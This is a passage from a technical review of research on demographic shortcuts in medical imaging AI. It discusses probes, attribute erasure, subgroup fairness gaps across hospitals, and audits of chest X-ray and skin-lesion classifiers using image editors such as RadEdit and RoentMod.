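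The probe detected sex in most of the encoders but race in none. Cajas and colleagues suggest that embeddings represent race in a form that a linear probe cannot read. But Glocker and colleagues obtained AUCs of about 0.78 with a single linear layer, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The probe may instead have missed race because of its detection threshold or the small samples of 2,000 images or fewer. Cajas and colleagues had also combined all non-White patients in MIMIC-CXR into one group.

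### Comparing the directions of race and disease

To distinguish scenario B from C, Glocker and colleagues trained a *multitask* network to predict disease, sex and race from one shared embedding. They reasoned that if race helped to identify disease, training the network to recognise race might change how well it detected disease. Its AUCs for "no finding" and pleural effusion were within about 0.01 of those of the ordinary disease models.

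The ordinary disease model is unlikely to have already learned to recognise race fully. If it had, a probe should have predicted race from it about as well as the multitask network did. The probe's average AUC was lower by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. The disease model could still have used a rough estimate of race.

The team then examined the embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. The method always produces directions at right angles, so the separation of race and disease is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use race to detect disease. A more useful finding is that Black and White patients showed no significant difference along the direction that best separated disease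 in either network.

However, the ordinary disease model's final scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025), even though the team had matched the groups for age and disease. This difference is consistent with the remaining gap in sensitivity. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships.

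### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, changed the training to vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute. They argued that if the model's unfairness depends on that attribute, encoding it more or less strongly should change how unfair the model is.

They added a second output that predicted the attribute, and changed the rule for updating the encoder to

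encoder update = update for disease + λ × update for the attribute.

A positive λ encourages the encoder to represent the attribute, a negative λ pushes it to discard the attribute, and with λ at zero the encoder learns only from the disease labels. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 values of λ. They then used a probe to measure how strongly each model encoded the attribute.

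#### Age and fluid around the lung

Most of the experiments concerned age. A model's use of age is hard to judge because age can affect both how an X-ray looks and the real risk of disease. Brown and colleagues therefore counted the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affected fairness without considerably improving performance.

An ordinary model trained to detect pleural effusion in CXR14 weakly encoded age. A probe estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age.

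The team measured unfairness by how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. A value of 0 means no steady change, and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age. They also built two altered training sets by removing patients, one to strengthen the link between age and effusion and the other to remove it. In the table, a negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer.

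| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age-probe error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | About 3 years | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | About 11 years | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced for age | About 0 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | About 19 years | −0.18 (p = 0.07) |

The effusion results follow the expected order and show that the test can detect a shortcut the researchers deliberately strengthened. They also show that a probe alone reveals little about how unfair a model is. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average unfairness was 0.0016 after training on the balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as high, after training on the data with the stronger link.

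The overall AUC did not show this unfairness, which appeared only when Brown and colleagues compared the models' error rates across ages. Ordinary models trained on the data with the stronger link had an average AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.882 for the original data and 0.883 for the balanced data.

#### Acne and enlarged hearts

The acne result came from a model that classified skin conditions. Patients with acne were much younger than the other patients, and the model strongly encoded age. It was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and its unfairness, 0.058 to 0.076, was greater than that of the deliberately biased effusion models. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age had no statistically significant effect on fairness.

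Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne might instead look different in older patients, for example, or the labels might be less accurate. However, the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the two cases differ less than one would infer from the p-values.

For race, the researchers trained models on CheXpert to detect an enlarged heart in Black and White patients. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47, p < 0.001). The researchers measured encoding here by the probe's AUC instead of its error, so a positive correlation indicates a shortcut. Some models were fairer than the original and no less accurate.

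This is stronger evidence that the model uses race than a probe can provide, because the researchers changed the encoding and fairness changed with it. But training an encoder to discard race may also make it discard features correlated with race, such as differences in how staff take the X-ray. The method also can't measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut causes, only whether the shortcut is present.

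### Removing an attribute from the embedding

Kim and colleagues measured how much diagnostic accuracy depends on a patient attribute. They used 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR and tested all 1,440 combinations of 24 attributes, 10 findings and six foundation models. The attributes were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 medical conditions from the patients' records. None of the six models had been trained on MIMIC-CXR.

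For each combination, they took the frozen embeddings X and used linear regression to predict them from the attribute a. They then subtracted the prediction, X̂(a):

X̃ = X − X̂(a).

For an attribute with two values, this roughly removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. They trained one linear classifier on X and another on X̃ to detect the finding, and defined the model's dependence on the attribute as

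dependence = AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃).

| Attribute | Probe AUC | Average loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |
| Smoking history | 0.649 | Less than 0.001 |

The models encoded sex most clearly, but removing it made almost no difference to accuracy. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes by how much the models depended on it. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read from the embeddings, reduced accuracy 12 times as much as removing race. Age was both strongly encoded and useful, and removing it reduced accuracy by 0.012.

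The strongest predictor of a model's dependence on an attribute was how closely the attribute was associated with the finding. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, the odds of the finding in patients with the attribute divided by the odds in patients without it. The size of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. Among attributes with two values, the strength of encoding explained only a further 0.6%. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and fluid in the chest, so a classifier for those findings would naturally draw on the parts of the embedding that encode heart failure. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order in all six models.

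#### Race and the gaps between groups

Kim and colleagues also compared diagnostic AUCs for White, Black, Asian and other patients. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 0.069, far larger than the 0.0015 lost by removing race. In the six main models, removing all the linear information about race reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Also removing the information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation increased it to 0.079.

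Some of this gap is probably noise, since chance alone would produce a difference between the best and worst of four groups, especially when some groups are small. Averaged over the findings, the groups' AUCs were close, at 0.752 to 0.767. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise found no significant AUC differences.

#### Limits of the measurement

The procedure removes only linear information. A small neural network could still predict race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.91, and sex with an AUC of 0.97. The linear classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied could not easily use the remaining information, but a more flexible classifier might. The team therefore also removed five attributes with a nonlinear method. Removing sex or race again had the least effect, about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure, although some information about both probably remained.

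The measure also shows only association. Subtracting race from an embedding removes whatever varies linearly with race, including signs of disease, and a new classifier trained afterwards can compensate with other features. The encoders were frozen, whereas developers often fine-tune the whole model for a particular task. All the main results come from one hospital, where many patients were in intensive or emergency care.

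These differences may explain why Brown and colleagues found a racial shortcut. They trained a model for one finding, while Kim and colleagues averaged over ten. The link between race and disease in MIMIC-CXR was concentrated in a few findings, so a low average could hide a larger effect in one of them.

Dependence is also limited because it uses AUC to measure whether an attribute improves accuracy, and a model can use race without becoming more accurate. In the earlier example, a model raises every Black patient's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, which increases their false-positive rate from 20% to 26%. If 20% of patients are Black, disease is equally common in all groups, and ill patients score on average 1.6 standard deviations higher than healthy ones, the overall AUC falls only from 0.871 to 0.870. A change in AUC as small as the one Kim and colleagues measured for race could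 therefore accompany a substantial change in who receives a wrong diagnosis.

Testing whether a diagnostic model uses the race it encodes requires measuring error rates at the decision threshold before and after removing that information. Askari and Golnari (2026) made this comparison in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erasing linear information about sex, race and age together, and report smaller underdiagnosis gaps between age groups.

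## Subgroup gaps when models move to new hospitals

A correction that narrows the gaps between patient groups at one hospital may fail at the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) with 3,456 DenseNet-121 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. They trained one model for every combination of four tasks ("no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 training settings and three random seeds.

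They then tested the models on five other collections: CheXpert from California, CXR14 and a smaller pneumothorax dataset from the NIH, PadChest from Spain, and VinDr from Vietnam. They also trained models on 32,259 skin images and 6,800 photographs of the retina.

### Encoding and missed disease at the original hospital

Yang and colleagues measured how often the models missed disease in each group. They used the false positive rate for "no finding", as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had, and the false negative rate for the three diseases. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. The gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For retinal disease, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80 was 43 points, while the gap between the sexes was 3. The gaps for skin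 images were below 2 points.

Probes found substantial information about all four attributes in the chest X-ray models' embeddings. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger subgroup gaps.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between probe AUC and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
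| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

A correlation of 0.71 means encoding strength accounts for about half of the variation in the gap, and 0.59 means about a third. The published p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from roughly 25 to 35 models. This would fit the 36 ordinarily trained models for each task and attribute, minus those the team excluded for an AUC below 0.7.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but the correlations alone do not establish this. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could separately affect how much demographic information a model encodes and how large its subgroup gap is. For example, a model that had learned almost nothing would encode little about age and give similar scores to every age group.

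The mix of patients does not explain all the gaps. When the team rebalanced the test set, as Glocker and colleagues had done, some gaps narrowed but others remained significant.

### What bias correction does

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- *ReSample* shows the network images from small groups more often.
- *GroupDRO* gives more weight to the groups on which the network currently has the highest loss.
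- *DANN* adds a second network that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding, and trains the encoder to make it fail.
- *CDANN* does the same, but takes the diagnosis into account, so that it compares patients who have the same diagnosis.
- A *moving average* of the weights over the course of training is meant to help the model generalise, without targeting any group.

On new images from MIMIC-CXR, several of these methods worked well. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Models trained with GroupDRO or DANN closed this gap and had a similar AUC.

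The fairer models did worse on other measures. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. (A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability have the condition.) The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores, which both combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

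#### When removing an attribute creates a gap

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain why complete removal can backfire. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If the embeddings of the two groups have the same distribution, the model must call the same share of each group ill. Call that share q. The error rate in a group is at least the difference between q and the true share of ill patients, so the two error rates must satisfy

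error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ |0.30 − 0.10| = 0.20.

DANN aims to align the model's representations of patients across groups, regardless of diagnosis. CDANN aims to align them only among patients with the same diagnosis, so the model can still call more people ill in the group with more disease. If CDANN's alignment were exact, the groups would have equal error rates.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of alignment on two CheXpert tasks after removing half of the women who had the disease. For an enlarged heart, the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.09 with ordinary training, 0.05 with overall alignment and 0.01 with alignment by diagnosis. Both kinds of alignment lowered the AUC by only 0.01. However, neither completely removed information about sex, since probes still recovered it with an AUC above 0.6.

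On Dutch census data, overall alignment removed almost all information about the attribute, but it increased the gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. Parikh and colleagues suspect that such methods helped in earlier studies because the methods had not fully removed the information.

### Gaps at other hospitals

A model's AUC on MIMIC-CXR was a good guide to its AUC on external data, but its fairness on MIMIC-CXR was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on external data for 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was negative for five combinations, so models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 for another three. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax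 and the combination of sex and race.

A gap changes when the move to a new hospital affects one group more than the other:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

One "no finding" model trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, had false-positive rates for women and men that differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so a subgroup audit at Stanford would have found nothing wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

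Parikh and colleagues show that a correction that aligns groups by diagnosis should still hold at a new hospital if only the frequency of disease in each group changes, and ill and healthy patients look the same as before. Overall alignment generally does not hold under the same change. Real hospitals differ in more than disease frequency. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between datasets in the images themselves as well as in how common each disease was.

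#### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

Developers often have to choose a model before seeing any data from the place that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, considering only models whose AUC on MIMIC-CXR was close to that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's external gap exceeded the smallest gap available, averaged over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute.

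Choosing the model from which a probe predicted the demographic attribute least accurately gave smaller external gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. DANN did best among the training methods. These results agree with the correlations on MIMIC-CXR and do not contradict Parikh and colleagues, since a model with less demographic information may still have some.

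The evidence for the rule is weaker than its p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce so small a value. The team seems to have applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the results, and more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller. The rule also describes an average, so it cannot guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

A hospital therefore cannot rely on a subgroup audit done elsewhere, even if the developer corrected the model for bias and the audit was sound. It has to repeat the analysis on its own patients. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models, and they recommended continuing to monitor each group after deployment.

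### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

Yang also led *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which examined CheXzero, a model trained without disease labels on MIMIC-CXR images and their written reports. To detect pneumonia, CheXzero measures whether an X-ray's embedding is closer to the embedding of "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia".

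The researchers compared the model's diagnoses with those of three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model's AUCs for three findings were between 0.917 and 0.938, and it performed as well as or better than the radiologists. But for all three findings, its gaps between groups in missed disease were larger than the radiologists' average gaps, especially between White men and Black women.

Those gaps were measured on few patients. If the 666 images had the same mix as the whole of CheXpert, only about 36 would show Black patients, and about 17 of those would show Black women. The false-negative rate uses only the images that show the disease, which would be fewer still.

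A separate test measured whether radiologists can recognise the attributes that models encode, which Gichoya and colleagues had not done. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, guessed the sex, age group and race of patients in 480 MIMIC-CXR images, with equal numbers from each group. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and slightly better than chance on race. A probe on CheXzero's embeddings had AUCs of 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice.

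On the full MIMIC-CXR dataset, CheXzero classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. This error was considerably more common still in some intersecting groups, such as Black women. An audit that measured errors by sex and race separately would have understated the error rate for these groups.

The ranking of models by subgroup gap can also reverse at a new hospital. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, CheXzero's gaps were consistently smaller than those of a conventional DenseNet with almost the same AUC, but on the external datasets the DenseNet generally had the smaller gaps.

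### What demographic subgroup analysis needs

An auditor first needs a record of each patient's attributes. Of the six X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include race, so their external results on race for the models trained in Boston come from one other hospital.

Each group also needs enough patients, both with and without the disease. On PadChest, CheXzero's false-negative rates for multiple nodules differed by 24 percentage points between women and men, but only 102 images showed that finding. If those images were split evenly between women and men and the false-negative rate were about 30%, the gap's 95% margin of error would be about 18 points. For tracheostomy tubes, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 100 points, meaning the model missed every case in one group and none in the other. Such an extreme result probably reflects very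 small groups.

In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC was 0.060. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046. A gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the absence of a significant gap is not evidence that a model performs equally well across groups.

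Repeated images of the same patient can also mislead an auditor. When Lotfinia and colleagues randomly reassigned race among patients, 52% of tests on false-positive rates were nominally significant if the tests treated every image as independent. When the tests resampled whole patients instead, 5% were nominally significant, the rate expected by chance.

Pooling hospitals also causes problems, much as it did for the pneumonia detectors of Zech and colleagues. In the pooled test, 40 of 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC, but none did within either hospital that recorded race. All the Hispanic patients in the pooled test came from MIMIC-CXR, so part of the apparent difference between racial groups was a difference between hospitals.

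Auditors should also report both false alarms and missed findings, because either rate alone can give the wrong impression of which group a model serves better. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13% of images of Hispanic patients without the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. But they detected the finding in 50% of the images of Hispanic patients that showed it, compared with 70% for White patients.

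Even a well-designed subgroup analysis cannot show why a gap exists. A demographic shortcut, a shared threshold, inaccurate labels or subtler disease in one group could all produce the same figures. An unlabelled subgroup that is more common in one group, such as patients without chest drains, could also produce them.

### Why studies disagree about encoding and gaps

Yang and colleagues found that stronger encoding correlated with larger gaps, whereas Kim and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy hardly depended on race. Their findings differ less on age, which produced some of the strongest correlations in Yang's study and noticeably reduced accuracy when removed in Kim's.

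*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct contrast for race. The researchers kept the encoder RAD-DINO frozen and trained different classifiers on its layers to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. Classifiers that used only the early layers encoded race least strongly (probe AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88), and classifiers that used layers spread evenly through the encoder encoded it much more strongly (about 0.945), yet both had some of the largest gaps between groups. The comparison covered only four combinations of layers, but it shows that weak encoding does not guarantee small gaps.

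The results probably differ in part because the studies used different measures. Gupta and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared AUCs, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial gaps appear mainly in error rates, so a study that used only AUC could miss them. Gupta and colleagues also balanced their test set, which removes gaps caused by differences in disease prevalence. Yang and colleagues calculated their main correlations on the original mix of patients.

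Yang and colleagues trained whole networks with different settings, so other differences between the networks may have contributed to the correlation. Kim and colleagues instead removed one attribute from a fixed embedding. This isolates the attribute's contribution better, but it tests only information that a linear classifier can use.

Askari and Golnari tested whether erasing the demographic information encoded by a model would narrow underdiagnosis gaps on CheXpert. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one encoder and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another, which suggests that this information contributed to the age gap. The Black–White gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first encoder, though the confidence interval included zero change, and only from 10.6 to 9.6 with the second.

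## Edited images that exposed shortcuts in chest X-ray and skin-lesion models

Erasing a feature from an embedding requires access to a model's internals, but an auditor who can see only the model's answers can change the image instead. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a simple test of a skin-cancer detector approved for use in Europe. Investigators compared the detector's answers before and after marking patients' skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and found that it relied partly on the ink.

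Swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays followed the same reasoning. However, nobody can draw a convincing enlarged heart by hand, so researchers have turned to generative models, which may change more than the auditor requested. If f(x) is the model's output for the original image and f(x′) its output for the edited copy, the difference is roughly

f(x′) − f(x) = effect of the requested change + effect of everything else the editor changed.

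### Editing an X-ray with a text prompt

Most recent editors are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, set out the steps. Training mixes random noise into a real image:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. A network receives the noisy image and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

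To edit an existing X-ray, the software can add only part of the noise and then have the network remove it under a new caption, such as "right pleural effusion". When a is 0.5, the image and the noise each have a weight of 0.71, so the broad shapes of the chest largely survive and the network fills in the detail. A setting called *strength*, from 0 to 1, controls how much noise the software adds. Another, called *guidance* (w), controls how closely the result follows the caption:

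noise to remove = prediction without caption + w × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption).

An image-editing model learns from the same kind of hospital data as a diagnostic model, so it can learn the same unwanted correlations. Pérez-García and colleagues point out that a model asked to remove a pneumothorax may also remove the chest drain. If a detector's score then fell, an auditor could not tell which removal caused the drop.

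RadEdit edits chest X-rays using two masks. The caption guides changes only inside an "edit" mask, and the software restores the original inside a "keep" mask at every step. The rest of the image can adjust slightly, which avoids visible seams. The researchers erased a pneumothorax while preserving the chest drain, and a detector still reported a pneumothorax. They also erased the signs of COVID-19 but left the markings that revealed the hospital, and a detector still gave a positive result. If the edits removed every sign of disease, the detectors must have used what remained. The masks work less well where the disease and the cue overlap.

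### RoentMod and its reader study

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built an editor that needs no masks. They combined RoentGen, a diffusion model that produces chest X-rays from captions, with the image-editing procedure of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. Neither needed further training. A radiologist compared settings on five images, and the team chose a strength of 0.4 and a guidance of 4. (The paper gives these two values the other way round, but strength cannot exceed 1.)

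The team then took 100 MIMIC-CXR images with no recorded disease and asked RoentMod to add each of eight conditions, which produced 800 edited X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 without knowing the prompts. They found 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. For six conditions, the requested finding was visible in most of the images:

| Requested finding | Edits that showed it |
|---|---|
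| Hernia | 99% |
| Lung mass | 99% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 97% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% |
| Enlarged heart | 92% |
| Pneumonia | 89% |

The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70% of the edits meant to add them, and the team dropped both from the later tests.

In a second study that mixed edited images with real ones, the readers accepted 487 of 504 edited images (97%) as realistic. This test was less demanding than it sounds, because readers could write a note if anything looked odd, and the team counted an image as artificial only if a note indicated this.

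### Adding one disease raised the scores for others

Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to test four models that each predict many findings. Two were DenseNet-121 networks from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained only on CXR14 and the other on four large datasets. The remaining two were foundation models: Ark+, trained on six public datasets, and Google's ElixrB, trained on MIMIC-CXR and about 650,000 private images.

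For each patient, the team compared the original image with six edited copies, each with one added condition. The models' probabilities were not directly comparable, so the team converted each one to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole dataset, then reported the median change.

Adding one condition changed every model's scores for all the others. ElixrB's scores changed most, especially those for pneumonia and oedema, which rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 points. Both foundation models tended to report oedema whichever condition RoentMod added. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the models used one disease as a shortcut to detecting another, in effect giving sicker patients higher scores for everything.

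An image's percentile can change a lot without changing the diagnosis. If most X-rays receive a pneumonia probability below 3%, a rise from 1% to 3% could move an image from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Such a rise can also be correct. For example, a mass is some evidence of pneumonia because pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer.

#### When the editor adds a second disease

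More seriously, RoentMod often added conditions that nobody had requested. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show oedema, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But they also saw one in 35–50% of the edits for each of the other conditions, and 46% of the edits meant to show an enlarged heart also showed oedema. When a model's score for an enlarged heart rose after RoentMod added a mass, the model may have correctly detected an enlarged heart that RoentMod had also added.

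The first reader study used only edited images, so it does not show how often the same readers would have reported an enlarged heart on the originals. Some of the 35–50% could be due to the readers' judgement rather than the editing.

Cooke and colleagues tried to deal with the editor's errors in three ways:

- They excluded images that readers had called unrealistic or that showed a disease outside the eight in the study. This left in the images with an unrequested enlarged heart.
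- They compared the models' probabilities with how often the radiologists had seen each pair of conditions together in the edited images.
- They used attribution maps to see where each model's attention moved after an edit. One of the TorchXRayVision networks focused on the added disease even when predicting a condition that would normally appear elsewhere. But the paper also cites evidence that such maps can look nearly the same after someone randomises a model's weights.

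Reporting the median change also gives some protection against findings the editor adds unrequested. Suppose 40% of the edits contain an unrequested enlarged heart. A perfect detector's score for that finding would rise in those images and stay about the same in the other 60%, so the median change would be small. This protection disappears when around half the edits contain the finding, and for oedema edits a large rise in the enlarged-heart score would be correct. However, an enlarged heart would not justify a higher score for hernia, which also rose when RoentMod added oedema. The editor's extra findings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they make the size of the shortcut uncertain.

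The editing itself may also have affected the scores, because the team compared real originals with edited copies and RoentMod may leave some trace in every image. A slight haze, for instance, might explain why both foundation models kept reporting oedema. The team could have separated the effect of the added disease from the effect of editing by running each original through RoentMod with a prompt for no disease and using that copy as the baseline. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edited images may contain subtle changes that human readers cannot see.

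#### Unrequested changes in other editors

Image editors instructed to change only the disease in an X-ray can also make the patient's race much harder to predict. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) edited diseases in X-rays and then ran separate networks that predict race and age. The race network's AUC fell from 0.996 on real images to 0.803 after edits by RadEdit and 0.791 after edits by BiomedJourney. With their own editor, which confines changes to selected regions, the AUC was 0.977.

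The comparison may be unfair to RadEdit, which received a standard mask for each disease instead of one drawn for each patient. The race network could also have failed because of unfamiliar artefacts in the images. Either way, if a diagnostic model relied on the same racial information, its prediction could change for a reason unrelated to the added disease.

Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, counted unrequested changes directly. Across 2,400 edits, they found them in 7% of images from RadEdit, 8% from the editor of Min and colleagues, and 9% from a third editor, PRISM. Their own method had a rate of 0.8%. It copies the original pixels back outside a mask A:

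final image = (1 − A) × original + A × edited version.

This guarantees that nothing changes where A is zero, but not that the mask covers the right area. In a blinded check of 240 edits, two readers found unrequested changes in 1.7% of images from the new method and 7.1% from RadEdit. Yet RadEdit had a large effect on the race network, which suggests that counting recognisable changes can miss others that affect a model.

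### Training on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also used edited images to train a new DenseNet-121. They combined 65,315 real CXR14 images with 136,000 synthetic ones and adjusted the labels to account for the editor's errors. For example, if radiologists had seen an enlarged heart in 40% of the edits for another condition, every edit for that condition would receive a label of 0.4 for an enlarged heart instead of 0 or 1.

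The table compares the new network with the TorchXRayVision network trained only on real CXR14 images. PadChest was an external test.

| Finding | CXR14, real images only | CXR14, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
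| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The paper gives the AUC gain in internal testing as 3–19%, but its CXR14 figures show gains of about 4 to 14 percentage points. The 3–19% range matches the CXR14 results in an earlier version (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), where the AUC for oedema rose from 0.77 to 0.96. On PadChest, AUC improved for five of the six findings, by 1 to 11 points.

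The improvement may not come entirely from removing shortcuts. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its synthetic images gave the new network indirect access to data from a second hospital. The older network was also an existing model that the team had not retrained on the same patients with the same settings. Ark+, despite its reaction to added masses, scored higher than the new network on PadChest for every finding except hernia.

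When the team repeated the editing test on the new network, most of the unwanted changes disappeared. But the test used the same editor that had supplied the training images, and its reference values were the same radiologist-reported rates used as labels. The network may have learned how to score RoentMod's images without losing the shortcut on real ones. It also developed the opposite error, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present, because the team had requested exactly one disease in each training edit.

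### Skin-lesion classifiers

With RoentMod, the auditor chooses which change to test. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead trained generative networks to find changes that would make a skin-lesion classifier switch between "benign" and "malignant", then asked dermatologists to describe those changes.

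The team audited five classifiers. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps, and DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model. ModelDerm was an early version of a product later approved in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller reconstruction of a competition winner. The audit used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

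The researchers trained a generator for each classifier and type of image. As in the COVID-19 study, a second network had to classify the generated images as real, and it had to be possible to convert them back into something close to the originals. This time, the classifier also had to give them a requested score. An earlier version of this method judged realism by comparing generated images with real images that had received the same score, which encouraged the generator to copy everything typical of malignant-looking images, including features the classifier did not use. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with all real images.

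The generator made both a benign and a malignant version of each lesion. Any side effect common to all its images should appear in both versions and therefore not affect the comparison. The RoentMod experiment needed this kind of control. Two dermatologists examined pairs based on 192 original images for each of the five classifiers, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They recorded which version looked more like melanoma and how the two differed.

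| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Accepted sign |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied | Debatable; may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | Debatable; may indicate the part of the body |
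| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied | Undesirable; probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | Concerning; may reflect skin tone or lighting |

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference in the audit, and all five classifiers used it. ModelDerm, however, treated darker pigmentation as a sign of a benign lesion in dermoscopic images, which its training data did not include. SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin, was the classifier most affected by darker surrounding skin. The generated images could not separate skin tone from lighting, so the study does not establish how much any classifier depended on skin tone itself.

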